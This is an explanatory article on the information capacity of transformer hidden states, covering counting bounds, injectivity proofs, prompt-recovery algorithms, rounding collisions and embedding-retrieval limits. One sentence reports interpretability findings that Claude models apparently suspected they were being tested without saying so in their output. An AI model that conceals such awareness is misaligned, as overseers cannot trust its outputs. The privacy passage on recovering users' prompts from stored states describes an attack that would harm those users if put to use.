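# How much text a single transformer hidden-state vector can encode

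## Hidden states, and what it means for one to encode a text

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns a text into lists of numbers, changes those lists in a series of layers, and then predicts the next piece of text. A hidden state is the list, or vector, at one position in the text after one layer. Every hidden state in a given model has the same length, called the model's width. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the width is 4,096 numbers, regardless of how long the text is.

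Published results differ widely on how much text one such vector can hold. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, found single vectors from which Llama-3.1-8B reproduces up to 1,568 tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, recovered only about half of a 16-token passage from vectors that models had produced while processing text normally. The two results are compatible because they concern different vectors and different senses of "hold".

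### From text to vectors

A model's tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, which has 128,256 entries in the Llama 3 family. "The dog chased the cat" is five tokens, one per word. The model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of the model's width. At this point the vector for "cat" is the same in every sentence that contains the token, because the initial embedding "carries no context information on its own" (*Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?*, 2026).

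Then come the layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Each has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network (the MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector already at the position:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

The running vector at a position is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes it as a shared channel in which the state after any layer equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added.

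Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the state. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to sum the values. It then applies a linear map and adds the result to the residual stream. Later positions get a weight of zero, which is why this kind of attention is called "causal". The MLP works on each position separately, so any information about "dog" in the vector at "cat" got there through attention.

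After the last layer, a matrix converts the state at each position into one score per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) formally defines all these parts.

### Which vectors can depend on the whole sentence

A 32-layer transformer produces 5 × 33 = 165 vectors for a five-token sentence, counting the embeddings. Few of them can depend on the whole sentence.

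All 33 vectors at "The" depend on "The" alone. The vectors at "chased" can depend on "The dog chased", but only from the first layer up, since the embedding below it is looked up in a table by token. Of the 165 vectors, only the 32 at "cat" from the first layer up can depend on all five words. This is why research on whole passages concentrates on the last-token state, the hidden state at the passage's final token.

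Causal attention allows the vector at "cat" to contain information about the earlier word "dog", but the attention weights on "dog" might be close to zero in every layer. Training rewards the model for predicting what comes after "cat", not for storing a transcript of the sentence.

The model doesn't need such a transcript either, because it keeps the earlier positions available. If the sentence goes on ("The dog chased the cat up a tree"), the vectors at the first five positions don't change. Software for running these models therefore stores the keys and values in a KV cache instead of recomputing them, and each new position attends to the stored copies. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) gives the usual description of the cache, in which the keys and values are linear projections of the hidden states, held for all past positions at each layer.

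The cache is much larger than a single state. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the formula for its size. For Llama-3-8B, this is 2 (keys and values) × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers per head, or 65,536 numbers per token, which is sixteen times the width of a hidden state. For the five-word sentence, the cache holds 327,680 numbers. The model uses all of these when it writes a sixth word, and the 4,096 numbers in the last-token state are a small part of what is available to it.

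### Input vectors, mid-layer states and whole positions

Papers speak of "a vector" or "a single token" for three different objects.

An input vector replaces a token's embedding at the bottom of the model. It need not match any of the vocabulary's 128,256 embeddings, since an experimenter can choose any point in the input space. All 32 layers then process the vector, and later positions attend to the keys and values that each layer computes from it. If the vector comes first in the input, these keys and values, 65,536 numbers in total, depend only on its 4,096 numbers. They therefore hold no more information than the input vector did, though the layers may have put that information into a form that later positions can use more easily.

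A mid-layer state is a vector that the model computes partway through its layers. It has the same length as an input vector, but the two are not interchangeable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) inserted mid-layer states into a copy of the same model, in place of a token's embedding, to get the copy to describe them. The copy produced nonsense until they fine-tuned it, because it had never received such vectors as input to its first layer.

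Last, there is the full stack of states at one position, which in Llama-3.1-8B is 33 vectors totaling about 135,000 numbers. Later positions draw on the whole stack through the KV cache. At an ordinary position, attention can add information from earlier text at every layer, so the state after layer 15 does not determine what the same position holds at layer 3 or layer 30. A result about everything that passes through "one token" may therefore involve far more storage than one hidden state.

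### Scoring a reproduced text

Cross-entropy measures how uncertain a model is about a text. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, and the cost of the text is the sum:

H = −log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₂ − … − log₂ pₙ

Suppose a model gives the five tokens of "The dog chased the cat" the probabilities 1/16, 1/64, 1/128, 1/2 and 1/8, each time given the correct earlier words. Encoding them takes 4, 6, 7, 1 and 3 bits, or 21 in all. If all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary were equally likely, each token would take about 17 bits, or 85 for all five. The model's knowledge of English accounts for the 64-bit difference. Now suppose that an input vector placed before the text raises all five probabilities almost to 1, so that the total falls to 1 bit. The vector has removed 20 bits of uncertainty, which Kuratov and colleagues call its information gain. This is a fairer measure than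 a count of tokens because it leaves out what the model could have predicted without the vector.

The other common score is the share of tokens that the model gets right, which depends heavily on the procedure used to measure it. Suppose someone has optimized an input vector to make the model reproduce the same five words, but the vector is slightly off, so the most probable first token is "A" instead of "The".

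Under teacher forcing, the experimenter counts one error and then supplies the correct token, "The". The model's top choice is "dog" given the vector and "The", then "chased" given the vector and "The dog", and so on to the end. It predicts four of the five tokens correctly, for an accuracy of 80%.

In greedy generation, the model's wrong "A" stays in the text. The model then predicts the next token from the vector plus "A", a combination the vector was not optimized for. The output might be "A man walked into town", with every token wrong.

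Real vectors fail in this way. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of vectors optimized for Llama-3.1-8B that reached 99.1% accuracy under teacher forcing but 0.4% under greedy generation. Almost all the teacher-forcing errors were at the first two tokens, where a mistake can affect the most later text during generation. Many projects use both procedures at different stages. Zhao and colleagues, for example, train their decoder with teacher forcing and then test it on text it generates freely.

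### Four meanings of "encode"

The claim that the vector at "cat" after a middle layer encodes "The dog chased the cat" could mean any of the following.

1. Different texts give different vectors. Had the sentence been "The fox chased the cat", the numbers at "cat" would have come out differently.
2. Some decoder can recover the text from the vector. A second network, trained on many such vectors, prints "The dog chased the cat" when it gets this one.
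3. The model can use the content in further work. Given the vector but not the sentence, the model answers "a dog" to a question about who did the chasing.
4. The model puts the content there in ordinary reading. Nobody optimized the vector or added a special token, and the dog is in there all the same.

Evidence for one of these need not support another.

The easiest claim to establish is that different texts give different vectors. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions about how training starts and proceeds, two different prompts almost surely give different last-token states. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no identical states. But this difference alone doesn't show that a text can be read from its vector, since a file's checksum also changes when the file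 does, and the file can't be read from its checksum.

A vector can be unique to its text and still be hard to decode. The same paper's recovery algorithm reconstructs prompts exactly, but it uses the states at every position. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries vocabulary entries until one produces a match, then moves to the second position with the first token known. For a five-token sentence and Llama's vocabulary, that takes at most 5 × 128,256 trials, or about 640,000. With only the last state, the same trial and error would have to search through whole five-token sequences, of which there are about 3.5 × 10²⁵. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the final state is possible in principle and leave an efficient method to future work.

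Information that can be recovered from a hidden state may play no part in what the model does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that takes three numbers i, j and k, computes the intermediate values i + j, i + j + k and k, and outputs the second. A probe, meaning a simple classifier or regression trained to read some property from a network's internal values, can read i + j from the first value perfectly, but overwriting that value would not change the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this gap between represented and used information one of its principles for the field. It recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation changes as expected. In a starker case, Tarasov and colleagues built optimized input vectors that reproduce a text without error,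 and found that the model lost almost all of its ability to answer questions when one of these vectors was placed before the prompt.

A decoder's failure to find content also doesn't show that the content is absent, since it may be in a form the decoder wasn't trained to read. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French. Through much of the middle and later layers, probes trained to tell French from English classified the last-token state as English, yet corrupting that state at any of those layers stopped the switch.

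An optimized vector gives no evidence about what a model encodes during ordinary reading, because the model did not produce it. Kuratov and colleagues showed that a vector exists from which the model can recover a long text, while Zhao and colleagues showed how much a trained decoder can recover from vectors the model does produce. Neither result shows that the model can use the information in the vector.

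### Why people try to read a passage from one state

Hidden states are numbers, and researchers want to describe in words what those numbers encode about a model's input. One approach is to take a state from the middle of one run, insert it into a second prompt, and have a model describe its content. *Patchscopes* (2024) does this with an unmodified model. In an example that Barez and colleagues reproduce, the second prompt lists a few items that each map to themselves ("cat" to "cat", "hello" to "hello") and ends in a question mark. The experimenter replaces the state at the question mark with the state under study, and the model tends to continue the pattern by naming what that state represents.

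Other groups train a model, called a verbalizer, to describe hidden states in words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports using one in safety tests of the company's Claude models, where the descriptions suggested that the models suspected they were being tested, even though their written output never mentioned it.

In such a set-up, the second prompt usually omits the original passage, so anything the description gets right about it must come from the inserted vector or from good guessing by the model that writes the description. These are hard to tell apart from the description alone, because a fluent model given the topic of an email can produce a believable email. Barez and colleagues also warn that a verbalizer may partly rebuild the original input from the state and then infer its explanation from that, with no insight into what the first model was computing. Before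 trusting a description that mentions a name from the third sentence of a long message, a reader needs to know whether one ordinary last-token state is likely to contain that name.

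## How many texts a fixed-width vector can tell apart

A vector identifies a text only if no other text produces the same vector. Computers store each number in a hidden state with a fixed number of bits, usually 16, so the number of different vectors is finite. But the number of possible texts multiplies with every added token. Comparing the two counts gives an upper limit on how long texts can be if each one is to have its own vector.

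### The counting bound

A vector of two numbers, each stored in 2 bits, has 4 × 4 = 16 possible values. A vocabulary of four tokens allows 16 two-token texts, so each can have its own value. The same vocabulary allows 64 three-token texts, so some of them must share a value.

In general, a vector of d numbers with b bits each has at most 2^(d·b) values, and a vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|^L texts of length L. Every text can have its own vector only if |V|^L ≤ 2^(d·b). Taking logarithms gives the bound that Kuratov and colleagues use:

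L ≤ d·b / log₂|V|

The Llama 3 vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so log₂|V| is about 16.97 bits per token. Llama-3.2-1B has a width of 2,048, so one vector with 16 bits per entry holds 32,768 bits, enough for 1,931 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B is twice as wide, so its vector holds 65,536 bits, enough for about 3,860 tokens.

These limits look less surprising in bytes, since 65,536 bits is 8 kilobytes, enough to store about 8,000 characters of English as plain text. Kuratov and colleagues packed 1,568-token texts into single vectors and found that the raw text takes up only about 0.8 times as much space as the vector. Packing a text this way reduces the number of positions the model processes from 1,568 to one, but it doesn't save storage.

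The bound depends only on the storage format and the vocabulary, not on the transformer. It therefore rules out longer texts but is no evidence that a real model gets close to it.

### Predictable text takes fewer bits

The bound counts every sequence of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. If only plausible texts need distinct vectors, a vector of the same size can encode much longer texts.

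A vector can distinguish longer texts if they only have to be plausible, and a language model's cross-entropy gives an estimate of how much longer. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.3-70B over 925 stories from Reddit, added up the model's uncertainty about each story and fitted a line to the totals against length. The slope was 2.56 nats per token, or about 3.7 bits. At that rate there are roughly 2^370 plausible stories of 100 tokens, compared with 2^1,697 possible sequences. Dividing the vector's 65,536 bits by 3.7 gives a limit of nearly 18,000 tokens.

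In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated a similar rate, about 1 bit per character. Converting this to bits per token requires the average token length, which *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) gives as 4.79 characters for web text with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The table applies these rates to vectors with 16 bits per number.

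| Kind of text | Bits per token | Limit at width 2,048 | Limit at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 17.0 | 1,931 tokens | 3,862 tokens |
| Web text at Shannon's rate | 4.8 | about 6,800 | about 13,700 |
| Reddit fiction under Llama-3.3-70B | 3.7 | about 8,900 | about 17,700 |

The last two rows are estimates that depend on the text and on the model used to score it. Scheibner and colleagues found that the number of bits needed per character of web text keeps falling as the model sees more context, out to about 10,000 characters, so the thousandth token of a page takes fewer bits on average than the tenth. Poems take clearly more bits per character than web pages or Wikipedia articles. A model's cross-entropy also overstates the true uncertainty of a text, so a better model, which would predict the text more accurately, would raise these limits.

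Text compression gives a check on the order of magnitude. Arithmetic coding uses a language model's probabilities to compress text. With the small model Pythia-160M, Kuratov and colleagues used it to compress books by a factor of 6.8. At that rate, eight kilobytes would hold about 55,000 characters, or some 14,000 tokens. Sequences of random words compressed by a factor of only 2.8 because they are hard to predict.

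All of this assumes a purpose-built code that reserves vectors for plausible texts, and a decoder that knows the code. Nobody trains a language model to encode texts this way in its last-token state.

### Stored bits and usable bits

A number stored in 16 bits usually carries less than 16 bits of information. In bf16, the format in which many language models run, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent and seven hold the digits. The exponent allows magnitudes from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸, but hidden states use only a small part of that range. If every number in a state has a magnitude between 1/16 and 16, only eight exponents occur. Distinguishing them takes 3 bits instead of 8, so each number has 11 usable bits. For a width of 4,096, this lowers the limit on random tokens from 3,862 to about 2,655.

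Noise lowers the vector's capacity further. If a decoder can't tell 0.501 from 0.502, storing them as separate values doesn't help it. Each time the smallest detectable difference doubles, every number in the vector loses one bit, so a vector of width 4,096 loses 4,096 bits, or about 241 random tokens. Capacity is lower still if the decoder needs a clear gap between neighboring vectors.

Rounding also limits what the model can compute. For every precision p, Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Every Bit Counts*, constructed a function and proved that a one-layer transformer can compute it with p bits per number but not with p − 1. The function is modeled on checking whether two inputs are equal.

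### Why different prompts almost surely give different states

A vector large enough to encode thousands of tokens could still be identical for many texts if the network discards the information that distinguishes them. Parts of a transformer discard information when they act on arbitrary vectors. Layer normalization, for example, rescales its input, so a vector and its double give nearly the same result. It was therefore reasonable to expect some different prompts to produce identical hidden states.

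Nikolaou and colleagues proved that in a mathematically idealized model, with probability one, no two different prompts have the same last-token state. Their theorem covers causal transformers with smooth components, a finite vocabulary and a finite context length. It assumes that the weights start as a random draw from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that gradient descent then trains them for any finite number of steps.

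The proof holds two prompts fixed and lets the weights vary. Let s be "The dog chased the cat" and s′ be "The fox chased the cat", let r be the last-token state, and let θ stand for all the weights together. Define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0.

Every component of the model is real-analytic, meaning that a power series reproduces it exactly near any point. This includes exponentials, softmax, layer normalization (with the usual small constant in its denominator) and the activation functions in all 18 model families that Nikolaou and colleagues checked. Combining real-analytic functions gives another real-analytic function, so h is one too. Such a function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. The older activation function ReLU isn't real-analytic, because it is zero for all negative inputs and then rises. For h, either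 the two prompts collide at every setting of the weights, or the settings where they collide have zero volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has zero area.

A single counterexample rules out the first possibility. With suitable weights, one attention head at "cat" attends almost entirely to the second position and copies in a value that differs between "dog" and "fox", so the final states differ. The same construction works for any two prompts whose first difference comes before the last token. If the last tokens differ, their embeddings are enough to make the final states differ.

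The vocabulary and context length are finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts. A union of finitely many sets of zero volume also has zero volume, so a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in it.

The proof also rules out the possibility that training later pushes the weights into a collision. It treats one step of gradient descent as a function from old weights to new ones. This function is also real-analytic, and outside a set of zero volume it can stretch and bend a region of weight space but can't flatten it to zero volume. So if the possible starting weights are spread out rather than concentrated in a set of zero volume, they stay spread out after every step, whichever batches of data the training uses.

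An engineer can still create a collision by giving "dog" and "fox" the same embedding, so that all prompts differing only in those two words have the same states. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to the last-token state after every layer and to other optimizers, including Adam, but notes that it doesn't cover common practices such as clipping gradients or updating weights in low precision. The theorem's argument about volumes also doesn't strictly apply on a real computer, where the weights can take only finitely many values.

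The theorem also sets no minimum distance between states, so two states that differ only in the hundredth decimal place satisfy it. With unlimited digits, even a single number could take a different value for every text anyone will ever write, so we can't use a result about real numbers to determine how much a vector of a given width holds.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues measured the distances between hidden states in trained models. Their 100,000 prompts came from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and The Pile, a large mixed corpus. They counted two states as colliding if all their numbers agreed to within about one part in 100,000, and none of the roughly 5 billion pairs came that close. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart halfway through the layers and 0.620 apart after the last layer.

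They also looked for collisions where these seemed most likely. They appended every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts with the closest states and compared all the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again found no collisions. In another test, they put 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia in front of the same unfinished sentence about the quick brown fox. The next word to predict is "dog" regardless of the passage. Yet the final-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B were always at least 6.2 apart, so the passage left some trace in the last position.

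Even with this many pairs, the tests put only a weak lower limit on how much information a state holds. If a model reduced every prompt to a random 64-bit checksum, the result would fit into four 16-bit numbers. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible checksums, so the expected number of collisions would be less than one billionth among 5 billion pairs and about one 50-millionth among 343 billion. A state with 64 bits of information about its prompt would therefore very probably have passed both tests, and 64 bits is less than the information in four random tokens.

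### Recovering a prompt from all of its states

The same paper's recovery algorithm, SIPIT, uses the states at every position to rebuild a prompt one token at a time. To speed up the search for each token, it puts an adjustable vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and uses a gradient to move this vector so that the computed state gets closer to the observed one. It then tries the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the vector first.

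Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful text and 10 random tokens. It recovered every token of every prompt, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took over an hour per prompt, and HardPrompts, an earlier method that searches for prompts using gradients, recovered nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. It also tolerates noise, as long as the error in each state is less than half the distance between the correct state and the nearest state a wrong token would produce.

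In the 20-token result, the algorithm had one vector for each token. At each position it already knew all the earlier tokens, so it only had to use the 768-number vector to identify which of GPT-2's 50,257 vocabulary entries came next. That takes at most 15.6 bits, so the result doesn't measure how much one vector can hold.

A search that uses only the last state can't proceed one token at a time, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts to try. The theorem implies that only one of them matches in exact arithmetic, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find it.

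### When prompts outgrow the storage

Hidden states have finite precision, so if prompts are long enough, some must share a state. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is guaranteed at 3,863 tokens. There are about 2^65,550 texts of that length, but a 16-bit state of width 4,096 has at most 2^65,536 values, which leaves an average of about 16,000 texts per state. Llama-3.2-1B, with a width of 2,048, accepts prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, which allows about 2^2,172,000 texts for at most 2^32,768 states. Almost all of these texts are gibberish, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their content. No 16-bit model of either width with a 128,000-token context window can give every prompt its own last-token state.

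This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about real numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues themselves list rounding among the ways to produce a collision.

Collisions can also occur long before the number of possible texts exceeds the number of possible vectors. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that the last-token states of a sequence and of the same sequence with its last token repeated get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the model's information about position fades with distance.

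The cause is that attention takes averages. Suppose the prompt is a ten-token question followed by a row of ones, and the last position attends equally to every token, including itself. For one number in that position's state, each question token contributes the value 1 and each digit contributes 2. The average is 1.333 with five digits and 1.375 with six, but 1.8333 with 50 and 1.8361 with 51. Between 1 and 2, bf16 can only store multiples of 1/128, so it rounds both of the last two averages to 1.8359, and the number no longer distinguishes 50 digits from 51.

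Barbero and colleagues found that the final states for such prompts converge in Google's Gemma 7B, even though real attention heads don't weight every token equally and a state has thousands of numbers. At around 50 repeated digits, the states were nearly as close as machine precision allows. When the digits varied, the states converged only in longer prompts. Putting a comma after every third digit kept them well apart.

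The closest pairs in the large collision test were also near-duplicates that differed only at the end. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, Nikolaou and colleagues found that these were mostly fragments of Python code, identical except for extra newlines after one of them. Even so, the final-layer states of one such pair from Llama-3.1-8B were 1.27 apart. The two papers' findings are compatible because they used different kinds of text. Ordinary prompts rarely consist of one repeated token, and their states stay apart.

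### How much rounding the states survive

von Strauss measured how much room there is between states before rounding merges them. The margin m of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between any two of their states. If every state moves by less than m/2, no two can meet. If states may move further than that, the closest two can both move to the point halfway between them and collide. The largest safe disturbance is therefore exactly half the margin.

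This gives a rule for rounding. If the rounded values are δ apart, each number moves by at most δ/2, and a vector of d numbers moves by at most √d · δ/2. Rounding is certain to be safe if

δ < m/√d

For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64, so the spacing has to be smaller than 1/64 of the margin.

To test this, von Strauss ran 100,000 film reviews and web pages through models from the Llama 3 and Qwen families and rounded the last-token states. In bf16, which the paper calls full precision, no two states were identical at any layer. Rounding to 8 bits produced no collisions either. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deepest layers, where the rule no longer guaranteed that states would stay distinct.

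The collisions at 4 bits probably come from the way the rounding works, not from a shortage of possible vectors. A vector of 4,096 four-bit numbers has 2^16,384 possible values, and telling 100,000 texts apart takes only 17 bits. The rounding uses one scale for a whole layer, set by the largest number in it. With 4 bits, any number smaller than one fifteenth of that maximum becomes zero. If a few numbers in a layer are a hundred times larger than the rest, rounding erases nearly everything else in the state. Von Strauss notes that such outliers widen the spacing between rounded values and that a finer choice of scales could do better.

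Nikolaou and colleagues also ran tests in which they rounded the model's weights, but not its states, to 8 and 4 bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between final states rose from 1.3 to 6.6 at 8 bits and 2.3 at 4 bits. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network that still computes its states in higher precision, so these tests don't measure how well a state survives rounding.

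Von Strauss tested prompts from 16 to 512 tokens long and found that the margins between states stayed about the same relative to the states' average size. But the distance between two states, divided by the number of tokens in which their prompts differ, shrank as prompts got longer, especially in the larger models. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because two unrelated 512-token texts differ at almost every position, so a similar distance is divided by nearly 512 instead of nearly 16. Still, if the total room stays the same while the number of tokens grows, less of it is left for each token.

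### What "lossless" means for a single state

Nikolaou and colleagues call transformer representations "lossless", and conclude that when a probe fails to find something in a state, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right in exact arithmetic, in the sense that the last-token state determines the prompt. It can't hold for all prompts once computers round the states to store them, though it held for every ordinary text that they or von Strauss tried at 8 bits or more. Even when the state determines the prompt, it may not contain the words in a form that anything can read.

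The difference matters for privacy. The paper argues that a company storing hidden states is in effect storing its users' text. SIPIT supports this if the company keeps the states at every position, since anyone with the model can then recover the prompt exactly. If the company keeps only the last state, an outsider has the more limited ability to check a guess. Given the model and a list of 100,000 messages that a user might have sent, the outsider can run each one to see which produces the stored state, and the collision tests suggest that only one will.

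This method fails for a message that is not on anyone's list. The outsider then needs a decoder that has learned from other texts how differences in wording change the vector. Such a decoder can't rely on exact matches. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the states of the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart. Someone who can recompute both states and compare them can easily tell them apart at that distance, but a decoder that has never seen either prompt could easily miss the difference.

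## What a dot product can read out of one vector

A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results to give a single score. It is the simplest way to read a hidden state. A linear probe takes the dot product of the state with a fixed vector and treats a high score as a sign of some property, such as French text. Many search engines also use dot products. A language model turns each document and each query into a vector, and the engine returns the documents whose vectors have the highest dot products with the query's. In some of these models, including E5-Mistral and Qwen3 Embedding, a document's vector is the last-token state after the final layer.

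A dot product can read less from a vector than an arbitrary decoder could. Suppose four documents have unit vectors in a plane, pointing north, east, south and west. The two documents closest in angle to a query vector score highest. These are always neighbors, so no query returns north and south together, or east and west, even though a decoder with a lookup table could tell all four vectors apart. In three dimensions, the document vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each of the six pairs then has a query that ranks it highest.

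### How wide the vectors must be

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how wide vectors must be for every group of k documents to come out on top for some query. Their documents and queries are vectors of length 1. For each group S, they require a query whose lowest score inside S beats its highest score outside S by at least 2γ, where γ is the margin. If C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n, the width d must satisfy

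d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

To prove this, take two different groups S and T, with queries u_S and u_T. Some document i is in S but not in T, and some document j is in T but not in S. The margin requirement gives

u_S · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ and u_T · (vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ

Adding these gives (u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and vᵢ − vⱼ has length at most 2, so the two queries are at least 2γ apart.

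The balls of radius γ around the queries don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin. Volume in d dimensions grows as the radius to the power d, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of the small balls can fit. Each group has its own ball, so C(n,k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and taking logarithms gives the theorem.

For a million documents and k = 10, there are about 2.8 × 10⁵³ groups, and the natural logarithm of that number is 123. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard in practice, the denominator is ln 11, or about 2.4, so the vectors need at least 52 numbers. The minimum rises to 425 for k = 100 and to 3,296 for k = 1,000, which is close to the width of the largest models in use.

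These last two figures understate the problem, because no width is enough to meet the requirement. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) showed in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that when there are many more documents than k, the gap in scores can't exceed about 1/√k. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, which is impossible once k is above about 25. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that if the margin only has to be close to the largest possible, the necessary width is proportional to k·log(n/k). For k = 10, going from a million documents to a billion multiplies that width by only 1.6.

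### Without a margin, width depends only on k

If any positive gap between the scores of the k retrieved documents and the rest is enough, vectors of 2k + 1 numbers work for any number of documents. For k = 2, document t can have the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). The query for documents a and b consists of the coefficients of the polynomial −(t − a)²(t − b)². Its dot product with document t's vector is the polynomial's value at t, which is zero for documents a and b and negative for all others. Scaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't change these signs.

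However, the gaps become tiny. For 1,000 documents, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues can guarantee with five numbers is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, far too small to survive rounding to 16 bits. Weller and colleagues acknowledge the construction in an appendix but call it infeasible in practice for this reason.

### Optimizing the vectors directly on the test

Weller and colleagues also looked for the best case experimentally. They optimized the document and query vectors directly by gradient descent on the test data, without a language model. The test had one query for every pair of documents. For each vector width, they added documents until the optimization could no longer get every pair right.

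| Width | Documents at the breaking point |
|---|---|
| 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 36 |
| 20 | 120 |
| 45 | 626 |
| 1,024 (extrapolated) | 4 million |
| 4,096 (extrapolated) | 250 million |

The extrapolated values come from a cubic curve, n = −10.53 + 4.03d + 0.052d² + 0.0037d³, which fits the measured points closely. But the measurements stop at width 45, and the last row is for a width about ninety times larger. Weller and colleagues conclude that even the widest vectors can't represent all pairs in a web-sized collection.

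At width 5, the experiment's optimization began to fail at 14 documents, although the polynomial construction works at that width for any number of documents. The experiment therefore measured what one optimization method could find. Bangachev and colleagues repeated it with up to 240 documents and two training objectives. With InfoNCE, the original objective, they got a similar curve. With a sigmoid objective, which judges each query–document pair separately as relevant or irrelevant, the optimization succeeded at widths close to 5, almost regardless of the number of documents, and produced larger margins.

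They suggest that InfoNCE is a poor match for the task. In their version, the two correct documents compete with each other, so the loss can't reach zero. Weller and colleagues' printed formula avoids this competition by adding the two documents' terms together, but its loss can approach zero even when only one of them outscores the rest.

### LIMIT

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing fewer than 50 things a fictional person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two documents answer each query. These pairs cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 of the documents. A smaller version of the test contains only those 46 documents.

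The table gives recall, the share of correct documents that appear among the top results.

| Model | Width | 46 documents, top 2 | 50,000 documents, top 2 | 50,000 documents, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever (Llama 3 8B) | 4,096 | 54.3% | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GritLM 7B | 4,096 | 38.4% | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 33.7% | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 29.5% | 1.3% | 8.3% |
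| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 19.0% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 83.5% | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | keyword matching | 97.8% | 85.7% | 93.6% |

The task is easy for a model that can read the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them and all 46 documents in one prompt.

Width can't be what stops the full-size models, though Weller and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to it. LIMIT uses only 1,850 different attributes, so a vector of 4,096 numbers has room for one entry per attribute, set to 1 if the person likes it and 0 otherwise. A query with a single 1 in the right place would then retrieve the correct pair every time. Scores did rise with width. Promptriever's top-100 recall was 0.1% with its vectors cut to 32 numbers and 18.9% with all 4,096.

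Even vectors of 32 numbers are nearly enough to retrieve the right documents. When Weller and colleagues trained a model with vectors of that size on the test queries themselves, its top-2 recall reached 85.5%.

### Why the models fail on LIMIT

In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of the low recall on LIMIT other than vector width. Replacing the attributes with dissimilar one-token nouns raised top-10 recall only from about 1% to 3%. Fine-tuning on part of LIMIT raised it to about 40% on the rest. They take this as evidence that the models had seen nothing like LIMIT's long lists of unrelated items in training. Weller and colleagues had ruled out that explanation because their fine-tuning reached only 2.8% recall, but their training examples used none of the attributes in the test.

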